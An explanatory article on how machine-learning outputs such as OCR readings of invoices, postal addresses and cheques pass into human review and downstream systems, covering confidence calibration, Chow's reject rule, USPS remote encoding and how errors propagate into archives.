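# How machine-learning outputs are used in human decisions after deployment: OCR, human review, error propagation and accountability

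## What happens between a model's output and a decision

A machine-learning model is a computer program that derives its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Organisations use such models to read addresses on envelopes, mark suspicious areas on mammograms, warn hospital staff of infection, estimate the risk that a child will come to harm, search police databases for a face and write software. The model produces an *output*, which may be a label, a score, a transcription, a ranked list or a text. A person or another machine then acts on the output. For example, a sorting machine drops a letter into a bin, a radiologist recalls a patient, or a detective applies for a warrant.

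How much harm a wrong output does depends heavily on what happens between the output and the action. A misread number does no harm if a person notices it in time, but may do a good deal if a payment program receives it first. The *deployer*, the organisation that uses the model in its work, decides most of what happens at this stage, including who sees the output, what else that person can see, and whether they have the power to change it. The *developer* that built the model is often a different company.

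### One invoice, from scan to payment

In a hypothetical case, a company receives an invoice for 1,320.00, made up of 1,100.00 for office chairs and 220.00 in tax. Somebody in the post room scans it, and the company uses a model licensed from a software firm to extract the total. The model uses optical character recognition (OCR) to convert the picture of the text into characters that a computer can process, and it also identifies which characters are the total. A smudge makes the 3 look like an 8, so the model returns 1,820.00. It also returns a *confidence* of 0.91, which is its estimate of the probability that the output is correct.

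The company uses an output without human review if its confidence is at least 0.95, the *acceptance threshold*. In the notation of *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a document X with confidence c(X) goes through automatically if c(X) ≥ t, where t is the threshold, and otherwise goes to a person. The chair invoice has a confidence of 0.91, so the system *rejects* it, which in OCR means withholding the output and sending the case to a person. Rejection has no bearing on whether the company owes the money. The share of invoices that go through without a person is the *acceptance rate*, which postal engineers call the encode rate or finalization rate. A higher threshold usually lowers this rate and gives the clerks more to do. The rule for striking that balance comes from the engineers who automated the processing of addresses and cheques.

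The clerk who receives the rejected invoice is the *reviewer*, the person who sees a model's output and can accept, change or refuse it. With the scanned page and the model's reading side by side, she adds 1,100 to 220 and types 1,320.00. A reviewer's decision to depart from the model's output, like this one, is called an *override*.

Some interventions affect more than a single output. In a hospital example from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a radiologist who notices a false finding changes the software's report, while a clinical lead can suspend the software. The clerk can only correct individual invoices. If the model misreads every invoice from the chair supplier, the finance manager decides whether to take that supplier off automatic payment.

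The accounting program receives the corrected figure and pays that amount. The program is a *downstream system*, meaning any software, office or procedure that takes a model's output as its input. If the same misreading had come with a confidence of 0.97, the clerk would never have seen it. The program would have paid 500 too much, and the wrong figure would have entered the ledger, the month's spending report and next year's furniture budget. This is *error propagation*, in which an error at one stage carries into the results of later stages. Whoever draws up the budget would be unlikely to notice the error, because 1,820.00 looks like any other ledger entry and the smudged 3 is not visible there.

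Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, argue that prediction, recommendation, decision and execution must be kept separate. The reading 1,820.00 is a prediction, the proposal to pay it is a recommendation, and the transfer is the execution. The decision is harder to identify. When a clerk releases an invoice, the clerk makes the decision. When an invoice is above the threshold, the nearest thing to a human decision is the choice of 0.95, which somebody in the company made months earlier. This affects who should answer for the missing 500, because the clerk did not see the invoice, and the developer supplied only a reading and a score, which the deployer chose to rely on.

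### When the confidence is wrong

The arrangement works only if the model's confidence scores are *calibrated*, meaning that they match the observed share of correct outputs. Among outputs with a confidence near 0.97, for example, about 97 in 100 should be correct.

Suppose the company receives 1,000 invoices a month. The model puts 800 of them above the threshold, with an average confidence of 0.98, and the other 200 go to the clerk. The model has misread 60 of those 200. The clerk corrects 54, misses 6, and introduces errors into 2 invoices that the model had read correctly. If the model is well calibrated, it is right on about 98% of the 800 invoices it lets through, whereas an overconfident model with the same confidence scores is right on only 92%.

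| | Calibrated model | Overconfident model |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices paid without review | 800 | 800 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Share of these that are right | 98% | 92% |
| Wrong payments without review | 16 | 64 |
| Wrong payments after the clerk's review | 8 | 8 |
| All wrong payments | 24 | 72 |

The errors have tripled, but the clerk still sees the same 200 invoices and makes the same 54 corrections. To detect the increase, the company has to check invoices it had chosen not to review, for instance by comparing a random sample of 200 automatically paid invoices with their scans. It should find about 4 errors if the confidence scores are accurate and about 16 if they are not.

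A common measure of the gap is the expected calibration error. One sorts the outputs into bins by stated confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and share correct in each bin, and averages the differences, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |correct_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of outputs in bin b and N is the total number of outputs. The overconfident model's 800 accepted invoices, taken as one bin, have a gap of 0.06. In *Beyond Logprobs*, Kumar (2026) used real invoices on which a language model got about 26% of fields wrong. Kumar trained a second model to estimate whether each reading was right, then adjusted the second model's scores to match how often the readings were right. The calibration error fell from 0.199 to 0.034 on a small test set of 267 fields.

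Good calibration is not enough for routing, because wrong outputs must also tend to receive lower confidences than correct ones. If a model is right on 90% of invoices and assigns 0.90 to each, it is perfectly calibrated, but any threshold will accept either all the invoices or none. How well confidence separates correct outputs from wrong ones is usually measured by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Kumar's adjustment barely changed the AUROC (0.928 before, 0.926 after), as expected from a method that rescales the scores but keeps their order nearly the same.

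Current models do poorly on both counts when simply asked how sure they are. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026), by Jin, Wang and colleagues at the Singapore bank OCBC, tested two models that read document images directly. The models' stated confidence and the agreement among five repeated readings gave AUROCs of only 0.54 to 0.74. Repetition helps little because a model repeats a systematic mistake in all five readings.

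In one of their examples, a model confused the sender of a document with its recipient, with a confidence of 0.953. In another, it gave the printing date as the issue date, with a confidence of 0.943. Such errors are also hard for a reviewer to catch, because the wrong value appears on the page and a clerk who only checks that it is there will find it.

To fix this, the bank scored each reading on outside evidence: whether the print is legible, whether the value is where that field normally appears, whether net and tax add up to the total, and whether a second model agrees. With errors limited to 10% of accepted fields, the bank could accept between 0.1% and 7.0% of fields using the models' native signals, and 49% to 72% using the new score. A 10% error rate is too high for payments, though, and with a 5% limit the new score's share on real invoices was 28%. The sum check would have caught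 the misread chair invoice, but it added little in these tests because most of the errors were well-formed values in the wrong place.

Kumar also reports that sending the least certain 20% of fields to people leaves 99.1% accuracy on the rest, compared with 73.3% for all fields together. These two figures cannot both be right for the same set of fields. Even if the model's output were wrong for every field sent to people, accuracy on the remaining 80% could be at most 73.3/80, or about 92%. The abstract gives the 99.1% figure for "the top confidence band", which may be narrower than that 80%.

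Confidence can also be too low. In *Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence* (2026), the average stated confidence on fields from account statements was 0.781, although an audit review found that all the extracted values were correct. An underconfident model doesn't let extra errors through, but with a review threshold of 0.95 it would send the clerk many correct invoices to check.

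A confidence score for one field does not apply to the whole invoice. A correct payment needs the right amount, currency, supplier, account number and due date. If each has a 0.98 probability of being right, and the errors are independent, the probability that all five are right is 0.98⁵, or about 0.90.

### Four ways to divide the work

The chair company processes easy invoices automatically and gives the rest to a clerk. Other organisations divide the work differently. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) distinguishes systems that decide straightforward cases and defer the others from systems that only aid a person who makes the final decision. These two arrangements fall between full automation and a model that checks a person's work, making four in total.

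| Arrangement | On the invoice | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides alone | The program pays every reading | Much scanned text that enters archives, search indexes and language models; credit scores that a lender simply follows; software agents that act without asking |
| The model decides easy cases, a person takes the rest | The clerk sees only invoices below the threshold | Addresses and cheques; some designs for breast screening |
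| The model recommends, a person decides | The clerk approves every invoice, with the reading in front of her | Sepsis alerts; risk scores for child-protection staff and judges; face recognition; software agents that ask for approval; many uses in breast screening |
| A person decides, the model checks | The clerk types the amount, and the program warns her if its own reading differs | Breast screening, where software looks again at scans that a radiologist has cleared; software that reviews programmers' code |

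The last two arrangements can involve the same clerk, model and screen, and differ only in whether the model's reading appears before or after the clerk makes her own. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) calls these AI-first and human-first workflows. The order matters because of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated output, or to miss what it leaves out, despite other available evidence. A clerk who finds 1,820.00 already in the box may confirm it even with the scan in view. If she has typed 1,320.00 before the model's reading appears, she at least has her own figure to compare with it. Experiments have studied how strong this tendency is in practice, including among breast radiologists.

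False warnings can make checking less reliable. If the program raises 50 warnings in a month and 10 of them point to real typing mistakes, a clerk who has dismissed the other 40 may well dismiss the next true one. The share of a model's alarms or matches that are correct is called its *positive predictive value*, which is 20% in this case. The term applies equally to sepsis alerts and face matches.

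The cases are also less clear-cut than they look in the table, because their classification depends on what counts as the decision. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) illustrates this with a self-driving car that must ask before changing lanes but brakes in an emergency by itself. Similarly, a hospital warning system decides by itself whether to raise an alert, but a clinician decides whether to give the patient antibiotics. In credit scoring, a lender may formally make the decision even though the score largely determines the outcome, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has held that producing a credit score can itself amount to an automated decision.

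### In the loop and on the loop

People who discuss these arrangements nearly always use the phrase "human in the loop", which has at least two meanings. Baum and Laux give two examples: an annotator who labels the training examples a learning system is least certain about, and a manager who can override a program's hiring recommendation. In the invoice example, the annotator would be someone who typed in the correct totals of several thousand old invoices before the model went into use. Her mistakes would not cause any particular wrong payment, though they might make the model slightly less accurate on all invoices. The clerk reviews live outputs, so her mistake can directly cause a wrong payment, such as 500 sent to a chair supplier.

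*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the confusion over the term *human in the loop* to the mixing of separate traditions. In aviation, the human must prevent harm; in autonomous weapons, the human must authorise the act; and in machine learning, the human's responses help to train the model. For decisions after deployment, the relevant meaning is an arrangement in which a person must act before an output takes effect.

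In a *human on the loop* arrangement, outputs take effect automatically while a person monitors them and can intervene. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. If payments wait for the finance manager's click, the manager is in the loop. If they go out at five o'clock unless the manager stops them, the manager is on the loop. The two arrangements may seem similar on an ordinary day, but if the manager is absent at five, no payments go out under the first, while all of them do under the second.

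The term "human in the loop" is also used inconsistently. European guidelines from 2019, as summarised in Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, define it as the capability for a human to intervene in every decision cycle, so a manager who can veto payments could meet the definition without ever handling one.

Putting a person in the loop does not guarantee that they pay attention. If a clerk must approve each invoice, none can proceed without her approval, whether or not she reads it. Baum and Laux deny that approving every invoice unread counts as oversight, and European law on automated decisions has also had to deal with approval without review.

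The annotator and the clerk can also be the same person. When the clerk changes 1,820.00 to 1,320.00, she corrects a payment, and the company may keep her correction as a training example for the next version of the model. This creates a *feedback loop*, a process in which decisions based on a model's outputs shape the data later used to train or judge it. With careful review, the loop improves the model. But the company's archive also holds invoices that no one reviewed, and Jin and colleagues count approved historical documents as a ready source of training labels, with sample checks to refresh them. If one of those documents contains a misread total and no sample includes it, the next model will be trained with 1,820.00 as the correct answer.

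## Reading addresses and cheques: when the machine passes a case to a person

The company with the smudged invoice needed a reason to set its acceptance threshold at 0.95 rather than 0.90 or 0.99. Post offices and banks have had to make the same choice for billions of envelopes and cheques, and character-recognition engineers derived a rule for it. Under this rule, whether to accept a machine's reading depends on the probability that it is right, the cost of an error and the cost of having a person check it.

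### From envelope to barcode

The sorting machines of the United States Postal Service (USPS) work from a barcode at the bottom of the envelope. It can hold the five-digit ZIP code, which identifies a delivery area, four more digits for a smaller group of addresses inside it, and two for the individual delivery point. For letters that arrive without a barcode, Srihari and Setlur, in *Pattern Recognition at the US Postal Service*, describe a chain that runs roughly like this:

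1. Equipment at the sorting plant takes an image of the envelope.
2. A computer called the Remote Computer Reader finds the address in the image and reads it.
3. The computer looks up the reading in the Address Management System, a USPS database that holds addresses but no names.
4. If it finds a match, a machine prints the barcode, and each post office on the letter's route sorts by it.
5. If it finds none, the image goes to a Remote Encoding Center, where an operator keys the address. The result goes back to the plant that holds the letter, which stays in the automated stream.

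The operator sees an image of the letter, not the letter itself. In the 1990s these images were sent over telephone lines, according to *Performing Remote Barcoding In-House Costs More Than Contracting Out* (1995), a report by GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress. The report adds that the Remote Computer Reader used the same basic technology as the character readers on the sorting line, but had more time for each address. An image therefore reached a person only after two automatic attempts to read the address.

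The database lookup in step 3 can catch errors that a confidence score misses. If the computer reads "173 Main Street" and the street has no number 173, the lookup exposes the mistake even when the confidence score is high. The lookup doesn't help if the computer misreads 113 as 173 and both addresses exist. Srihari and Setlur also mention failures unrelated to handwriting, such as missing compass directions like "SW" and inserts that have slipped out of line with the envelope's window. They describe a plan to try a commercial database that includes names. If "123 Main St" could be north or south, and the database lists John Doe at the southern address, his letter can go there without an operator.

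Operators (or "keyers") at the encoding centre process an average of 879 images an hour, about one every 4.1 seconds, according to the letter carriers' union magazine *The Postal Record* (2022). Apodaca, a supervisor there, puts the pace at around 900 images and 7,150 keystrokes an hour in *On the Job*, or about eight keystrokes per image. Operators need so few because they follow prompts and shortcuts, keying only enough for the system to identify the address rather than typing it in full.

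Keyers can also give a partial answer. The Postal Record describes an envelope addressed to the yellow house across from the gas station and next to the drugstore. It had a ZIP code, so the keyer sent it on to the post office for that code, where somebody might know the house.

### Thirty years of fewer images

Srihari and Setlur report that the encode rate, the postal name for the acceptance rate, rose from 35% in 1996 to 90% in 2004. Over the same years, the number of pieces that needed keying fell from 24 billion to 6 billion a year. Encoding centres fell from a peak of 55 in 1998 to 15. Srihari's group at the University at Buffalo was a pioneer of this technology and so had a stake in its success, but later figures from other sources show the same trend.

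The Salt Lake Tribune's *The first and last of its kind* (2016) adds counts for 1997 and 2015. The most recent daily volume comes from *The Postal Service's digital detectives are marking a milestone*, which USPS published in April 2024 for the thirtieth anniversary of the Salt Lake City centre. That centre has been the only one since 2014. The table multiplies daily averages by 365 to get annual figures.

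| Year | Images sent to operators | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 24 billion | Srihari and Setlur |
| 1997 | 19 billion | The Salt Lake Tribune |
| 2004 | 6 billion | Srihari and Setlur |
| 2015 | 2 billion | The Salt Lake Tribune |
| 2021 | about 1.7 billion (4.7 million a day) | The Postal Record |
| 2022 | about 1.1 billion (3 million a day) | The Postal Record |
| 2024 | about 0.8 billion (2.3 million a day) | USPS |

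The figures in the first row may be unreliable. If the 24 billion pieces that the computer could not read in 1996 were 65% of the total, it processed about 37 billion that year. If the 6 billion it could not read in 2004 were 10%, the total had risen to 60 billion. The volume may have grown as USPS connected more plants, or the two pairs of figures may count different things. In 1995 GAO projected about 23 billion letters a year for the finished network, so the 1996 figure might even be a forecast later mistaken for a count. The fall between 1996 and 2004 is far too large for this uncertainty to change the overall trend.

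Better machine reading is only part of the explanation, since people also send far fewer handwritten letters. USPS gives both reasons. It says its machines could read fewer than half of addresses in the 1990s and can now read about 99%. The Salt Lake Tribune reported the same 99% for letters in 2016, but only about 80% for packages.

USPS had expected to need the operators for much less time. Its *Additional Remote Computer Read (RCR) Decision Analysis Requests* (1991) considered a system that would pay for itself with no operators if the new reader performed as hoped. When the Salt Lake City centre opened in 1994, it was expected to run for ten years. It still had more than 730 employees in 2024. Nationally, the number of keyers had peaked at about 32,000.

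The centre's manager, Barbara Batin, told The Postal Record that the machines take the easier mail and leave operators the images that need a little more time. An operator error rate measured on the ordinary mail of 1996 would therefore be too low for the harder mail that operators read in 2024.

### Chow's rule

The engineer C. K. Chow published the rule for rejecting doubtful readings in a 1957 paper on character recognition and returned to it in 1970. The rule comes from comparing two expected losses.

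Let p be the probability that a reading is correct, E the cost of a wrong reading that goes through, and R the cost of having an operator key the image. Assume for now that the operator never errs. Accepting the reading costs E if it is wrong and nothing if it is right, so the expected cost is (1 − p)E. Rejecting it costs R in every case. Accepting is at least as cheap when

(1 − p)E ≤ R

and therefore when

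p ≥ 1 − R/E.

The right-hand side is the acceptance threshold, which depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If an error costs 20 times as much as a review, the threshold is 1 − 1/20, or 0.95. The invoice company's choice therefore makes sense if a wrong payment costs it about 20 times as much as a clerk's check. If a review costs more than an error, the threshold falls below zero and the machine should accept everything.

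GAO reports actual costs that can be used as R for the mail. Between July 1994 and March 1995, keying 1,000 images cost $28.18 in centres staffed by postal employees, or about 2.8 cents an image, and $26.61 at contractors' sites. USPS knew that contractors would be cheaper but agreed to use its own staff, partly because it hoped for better relations with the postal workers' union, so R partly reflected a labour dispute.

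The choice between in-house and contract keying hardly affects the threshold, which is 0.972 at the in-house price and 0.973 at the contractors' price if an error costs $1. But GAO estimated that in-house keying, with the mix of permanent and temporary staff the union had agreed to, would cost $86 million a year more than contracting out once the network handled 23 billion letters.

The cost of an error, E, is harder to estimate and differs between parts of the address. A wrong ZIP code can send a letter to the wrong end of the country, while a mistake in the last two digits, which identify the delivery point, leaves it at the right post office, where a carrier may spot the mistake before setting out. The acceptable error rate therefore differs by field. If a wrong ZIP code costs $1 and a wrong delivery point 20 cents, the thresholds at R = 2.8 cents are about 0.97 and 0.86. A system can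 also accept the ZIP code and leave the finer digits unresolved. GAO describes a similar choice for keyed mail, where plants could ask operators for a partial barcode, which took less time to key but made the letter more expensive to sort later.

Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, state Chow's rule for a choice between two classes and write out what happens to errors and rejects as the threshold t rises. If f(w) is the density of cases with confidence w, then

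share rejected = ∫ f(w) dw, taken from ½ to t

share accepted and wrong = ∫ (1 − w) f(w) dw, taken from t to 1.

Raising t slightly moves cases with confidence close to t from the second integral to the first. A fraction 1 − t of these cases was wrong, so avoiding one error takes 1/(1 − t) additional reviews on average. At a threshold of 0.972, that is about 36 images. Keying them at 2.8 cents each costs roughly $1, which is the assumed cost of an error. Above this threshold, the additional keying would cost more than the errors it prevented.

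The same reasoning limits how many cases a threshold can send to people. If the machine is well calibrated, every case it rejects has a probability of error above 1 − t, so more than a fraction 1 − t of the rejected cases are errors, and these cannot outnumber the machine's total errors. If such a machine misreads 2% of all letters, a threshold of 0.95 can reject at most 0.02/0.05, or 40%, of them. A machine with the same error rate that rejects 60% of the mail at that threshold must be underconfident.

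### When the operator can be wrong too

Operators do make mistakes. Let h be the probability that the operator keys the wrong address, and suppose that this costs the same E. Rejecting now costs R + hE, and the machine should accept when (1 − p)E ≤ R + hE, which gives

p ≥ 1 − h − R/E.

If the operator can make mistakes, the threshold for accepting the machine's reading falls by h, whatever an error costs. This is because sending the image to the operator no longer guarantees a correct result. The table uses R = 2.8 cents and illustrative error costs.

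| Cost of an error | Threshold if operators never err | Threshold if operators err on 2% |
|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | 0.859 | 0.839 |
| $1 | 0.972 | 0.952 |
| $5 | 0.994 | 0.974 |
| $50 | 0.999 | 0.979 |

In the middle column, the threshold approaches 1 as errors become more expensive. In the last column it cannot exceed 0.98, because a machine with a 1.5% chance of being wrong is still more reliable than a person with a 2% chance, however expensive the error. An organisation that sends everything to people when the stakes are high is assuming that h is close to zero.

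USPS did not always know h. GAO found similar speeds at the two kinds of centre (729 images per console hour for postal employees, 756 for contractors), but it could not compare accuracy. The programme that measured errors at contractors' sites was not in use at the postal ones, and USPS was still negotiating with the unions over how to monitor their members. Contractors' pay depended on both accuracy and speed. They faced financial penalties for inaccurate work, earned a bonus above 650 images an hour and paid a penalty below 640. By 2022 USPS tested its keyers on speed and accuracy twice a week.

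An average value of h hides a good deal, because people find some images much harder than others. The approach known as *learning to defer* estimates h separately for each case. It requires a set of images for which one has the machine's reading, the operator's entry and the correct address. From these one can train a model to estimate, for a new image x, both the probability p(x) that the machine is right and the probability h(x) that an operator would be wrong. The rule is the same as before:

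accept if p(x) ≥ 1 − h(x) − R/E.

Another version trains a single model with "defer" as one of its possible answers and counts the operator's mistakes as losses whenever the model defers.

Suppose the machine's reading has a 0.90 chance of being right on each of two envelopes, and an error costs $1. The first envelope has a neatly printed address under a reflection from the plastic window. Operators misread such images 1% of the time, so the threshold is 1 − 0.01 − 0.028 = 0.962, and the image should go to an operator. The second is in a scrawl that operators misread 30% of the time, so its threshold is 0.672, and the machine's reading should be used. A single threshold would treat both envelopes alike, even though an operator is more accurate than the machine on the first and less accurate on the second. The idea has since spread to medicine, including designs for breast screening in which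 software decides which scans a radiologist needs to read.

h(x) is hard to estimate for images the machine accepts, because operators in an ordinary encoding centre see only the ones it rejects. To get that data, the post office has to send operators some letters that the machine could have handled. It must also repeat this from time to time, because a new version of the reader changes which images reach the centre. The value of h also depends on the operator's circumstances. The Salt Lake Tribune reported that many keyers worked twelve hours a day, six days a week, for almost a month to meet the holiday demand of 2015. Their error rate in that month probably differed from their rate in March.

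### When the probabilities are wrong

Chow's rule is optimal only if p is the true probability. Suppose an overconfident reader gives 0.98 to a group of letters on which it is right 92% of the time. With an error cost of $1, the threshold is 0.972, so the machine's reading is accepted for every letter in the group, at an expected cost of 8 cents each. Keying them would have cost 2.8 cents each. An underconfident reader causes a smaller loss, through unnecessary keying. If it gives 0.94 to letters that it reads correctly 99% of the time, the post office pays 2.8 cents a letter to avoid an expected loss of 1 cent.

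Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, show that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejects when the estimated probabilities contain errors. They propose a separate threshold for each class, which for a ZIP code would mean one for each digit. If a reader is overconfident when it answers 7 but well calibrated when it answers 4, a single threshold must either accept too many false 7s or reject too many good 4s. A higher threshold for 7s alone avoids both problems. Fumera and colleagues tested the method on remote-sensing images, where it did better than the single threshold.

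Separate thresholds for each class can correct a bias that is consistent within a class. They help less with an error that affects many classes, such as when a new style of envelope lowers accuracy on every digit but leaves the confidence scores unchanged.

Small mistakes in h or p affect the rule more than a modest change in keying costs. With an error cost of $1, a 10% rise in keying costs moves the threshold by about 0.003, while a mistake of 0.02 in h moves it by 0.02. Overstating p by 0.02 has the same effect as setting the threshold 0.02 too low. GAO knew the cost of keying to the cent, but nobody at the postal sites was measuring h.

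### Buying fewer errors with more keying

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a system for reading handwritten addresses can use a looser or a stricter threshold. With the looser threshold, it accepts 64% of pieces, and 0.8% of all pieces go through with a wrong ZIP code. With the stricter one, it accepts 51%, and 0.4% of all pieces go through with a wrong ZIP code. The stricter threshold halves the errors but sends another 13% of all mail to operators.

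If 36 million handwritten pieces arrive each day, operators key an additional 13%, or 4.68 million images. Wrong ZIP codes fall from 288,000 to 144,000 a day, so operators key 32.5 extra images for each error avoided.

At the in-house price of 1994–95, processing 32.5 images cost 92 cents, so the stricter setting is worth having if a wrong ZIP code costs more than that. At 729 images per console hour, the stricter setting needs about 6,400 more console hours a day.

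Of the 4.68 million extra images that the stricter setting sends to operators, the looser setting gets 144,000 wrong, or 3.1%. The operators would therefore mostly be retyping correct answers. If they got 1% of the images wrong, they would introduce 46,800 new errors, and the number of extra images per error avoided would rise from 32.5 to 48. If they got more than 3.1% wrong, the stricter setting would increase the total number of errors.

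### The cheque reader of 1998

Banks face the same trade-off with the amount on a cheque. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes a system that reads these amounts. For such a machine to be worth buying, the paper reports, banks required it to read 50% of cheques with less than 1% error, with the other half going to human operators. The paper gives this as 50% correct, 49% rejected and 1% wrong.

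A cheque states the amount twice, in numerals and in words. To keep the task simple and fast, the system reads only the numerals. It first marks the areas that might contain the amount. This is easy on personal cheques but hard on business cheques, where the date, the cheque number or a "not to exceed" limit can look like a sum of money. The system then cuts each area into pieces of ink and groups them in many possible ways. A neural network called LeNet-5 scores each group as one of 95 characters or as rubbish. The system discards every string of characters that is not a well-formed amount. Each remaining interpretation has a penalty that adds up the uncertainty from the earlier steps, and the system chooses the one with the lowest penalty.

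The penalty itself is no use as a confidence score, because a faint cheque collects high penalties on every interpretation. What matters is how far the winner is ahead of its rivals. The system therefore estimates the probability of the winning amount from its score relative to the scores of all well-formed amounts. In a simplified case with two candidates whose penalties are a and b, the probability of the first is

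e^(−a) / (e^(−a) + e^(−b)).

Suppose a system could read a clean cheque as $45.00, with a penalty of 2, or as $46.00, with a penalty of 4. The $45.00 reading gets a probability of 0.88. On a smudged cheque the penalties are 6 and 12, both worse than on the clean one, but the better reading gets a probability of 0.998. With a threshold of 0.95, the system would accept the smudged cheque and send the clean one to an operator.

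On 646 machine-printed business cheques, the system read 82% correctly, misread 1% and rejected 17%. The previous system read 68% of the same cheques correctly, misread 1% and rejected 31%. LeCun and colleagues kept the error rate at 1% and used the improvement to reduce rejects, which cut the number of cheques left for operators by nearly half.

The 1% is a share of all cheques. Of those that the new system accepted, it read about 1 in 83 wrongly. The 1% is also based on only about six errors in 646 cheques, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.3% and 2%. Machine-printed business cheques are also easier to read than handwritten ones, although the paper says that the system was among the first to meet the banks' standard on representative mixtures of business and personal cheques. In 1995, an independent test by systems integrators had ranked it ahead of the other commercial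 readers. Several American banks had been using it since June 1996. The paper's abstract and results say that it read millions of cheques a day, but the introduction says millions a month.

At an error rate of 1%, a million cheques produce 10,000 wrong amounts that no operator sees. The banks accepted these errors when they set their standard, much as the invoice company did when it chose 0.95.

### Why the arrangement works for letters and cheques

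This way of dividing the work suits letters and cheques partly because people notice mistakes quickly. A carrier can spot a letter for a street outside her route, and a customer can compare a bank statement with what she wrote. Checking the accepted cases is also cheap. At the in-house price of 1995, USPS could have had operators key a random sample of 10,000 accepted letters for about $282 and compared the results with the barcodes. Such a sample also provides the evidence on operators required for learning to defer. Counting only complaints and returned letters would underestimate the machine's errors, since some people throw away a neighbour's mail.

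The reference database stops machine readings that match no real address, and it lets an operator identify an address from a few keystrokes. Cheques have no equivalent list of correct amounts. Requiring amounts to be well formed eliminates some misreadings, but it can't catch $45.00 misread as $46.00, because both are well formed. The system could have checked the figures against the amount in words, but it did not read the words.

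Operators also work from the image itself. The invoice clerk had the machine's reading beside the scan, but a postal operator receives an address the machine couldn't match, so she has no finished answer to approve. She has to read the envelope herself, which leaves little opportunity for automation bias. Like the machine, though, she sees only the photograph, so if it cuts off the last line of the address, she can't read that line either.

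Concentrating the work has created a different risk. Any keyer in Salt Lake City can now process images from anywhere in the country, which evens out the load between regions, but Batin told The Salt Lake Tribune that the centre had become "a single point of failure". If it closes for a day, nobody is there to receive the cases that miss the threshold, so the plants have to hold the letters, sort them by hand or accept readings that they would normally refuse.

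Batin told The Postal Record that the centre's staff have also done "image tagging for artificial intelligence". Their mistakes, like the invoice clerk's, can therefore end up in a model's training data. Mail at least gets a later check, because the letter has to be delivered. Scanned text that passes the threshold and goes into an archive or a search index may never be read by anyone who knows what the page said.

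## Scanned text as input to archives, search and language models

When a library scans an old newspaper, OCR software turns each page image into text, and most users then work with the text alone. Search engines index it, historians count words in it, and software companies copy it into the training data of language models. If the software misreads a word, a person who searches for the correct word won't find the page, and a person who reads the wrong word has little reason to check the image.

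### From characters to words and numbers

Researchers usually measure OCR quality per character. The *character error rate* (CER) is the number of characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the machine's text, divided by the length of the correct text. The *word error rate* (WER) is calculated the same way, using words instead of characters.

If OCR reads each character correctly with probability a, and errors are independent, it reads a string of n characters without error with probability aⁿ. At 99% character accuracy, it therefore reads about 95% of five-letter words and 90% of eleven-digit numbers without error.

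| String | Intact at 99% character accuracy | Intact at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Five-letter word | 95.1% | 99.5% |
| Eleven-digit number | 89.5% | 98.9% |
| Phrase of three five-letter words | 86.0% | 98.5% |
| Page of 3,000 characters | almost never | 5.0% |

A human reader can often repair a damaged word, since "tbe" is almost certainly "the", but a wrong digit in a number, such as the eleven-digit full delivery code in a USPS barcode, produces a different number.

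Later stages add more losses. Suppose an archive runs software that finds people's names in the scanned text and links each one to a catalogue entry. If OCR leaves 95% of the names intact, the software finds 90% of those, and it links 90% of the names it finds to the right entry, then 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90, or about 77%, of the mentions are linked correctly. A researcher who uses the catalogue can't tell at which stage a missing mention was lost.

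### Clustered errors

Real errors are correlated, because a fold in the paper or a badly exposed frame of microfilm damages many neighbouring characters at once. Two imaginary archives could therefore have the same character accuracy of 99% but different distributions of errors. In the first, errors fall evenly over all pages. In the second, 98% of pages are perfect and the other 2% have half their characters wrong.

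| | Scattered errors | Clustered errors |
|---|---|---|
| Five-letter words intact | 95.1% | 98.1% |
| Eleven-digit numbers intact | 89.5% | 98.0% |
| Pages per million where a search misses a five-letter name that appears four times | about 6 | about 17,600 |

Clustered errors leave more words intact overall, but they remove the protection that repetition gives. When errors are scattered, a name that appears four times on a page is almost always read correctly at least once, whereas on a ruined page all four mentions are usually misread. Clusters also make quality checks less reliable. A librarian who inspects 20 random pages of the second archive has about a two in three chance of seeing no bad pages.

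*When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) compared OCR systems on 175 page images from microfilm of Uruguayan government papers, produced mainly during the military dictatorship of 1973–1985. Errors clustered strongly on some pages. A *vision-language model* (VLM), which combines an image reader with a language model and writes out a page much as a chatbot writes an answer, had the lowest median character error rate (CER), at 1.72%. Its mean was 11.17% because it failed badly on a minority of pages. Some VLMs skipped whole passages, and some repeated text endlessly, often at long rows of dots. docTR, a traditional OCR program, had a much worse median (5.74%) but a slightly better mean (10.23%), so the choice between the two systems depends on whether the archive compares medians or means.

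Errors can also spread from damaged words to their neighbours. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) altered about 5% of the characters on otherwise clean pages and measured the error rate on the words they had left alone. That rate rose to 7.3 times its level on unaltered pages with one VLM, and to between 1.2 and 2.7 times with two traditional OCR programs.

### Losses in analysis, search and question answering

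How much OCR errors matter depends on what the text is for. In 2020 van Strien and colleagues tested three language-processing tasks on historical text: splitting text into sentences, recognising names, and identifying the grammatical relations between words. *Optical Character Recognition of 19th Century Classical Commentaries* (2021) reports that they found the least harm where the OCR text had a similarity of more than 0.9 to the correct text, on a scale where 1 means identical. That range is wide, since at a character accuracy of 90%, only 59% of five-letter words would be correct if errors were independent.

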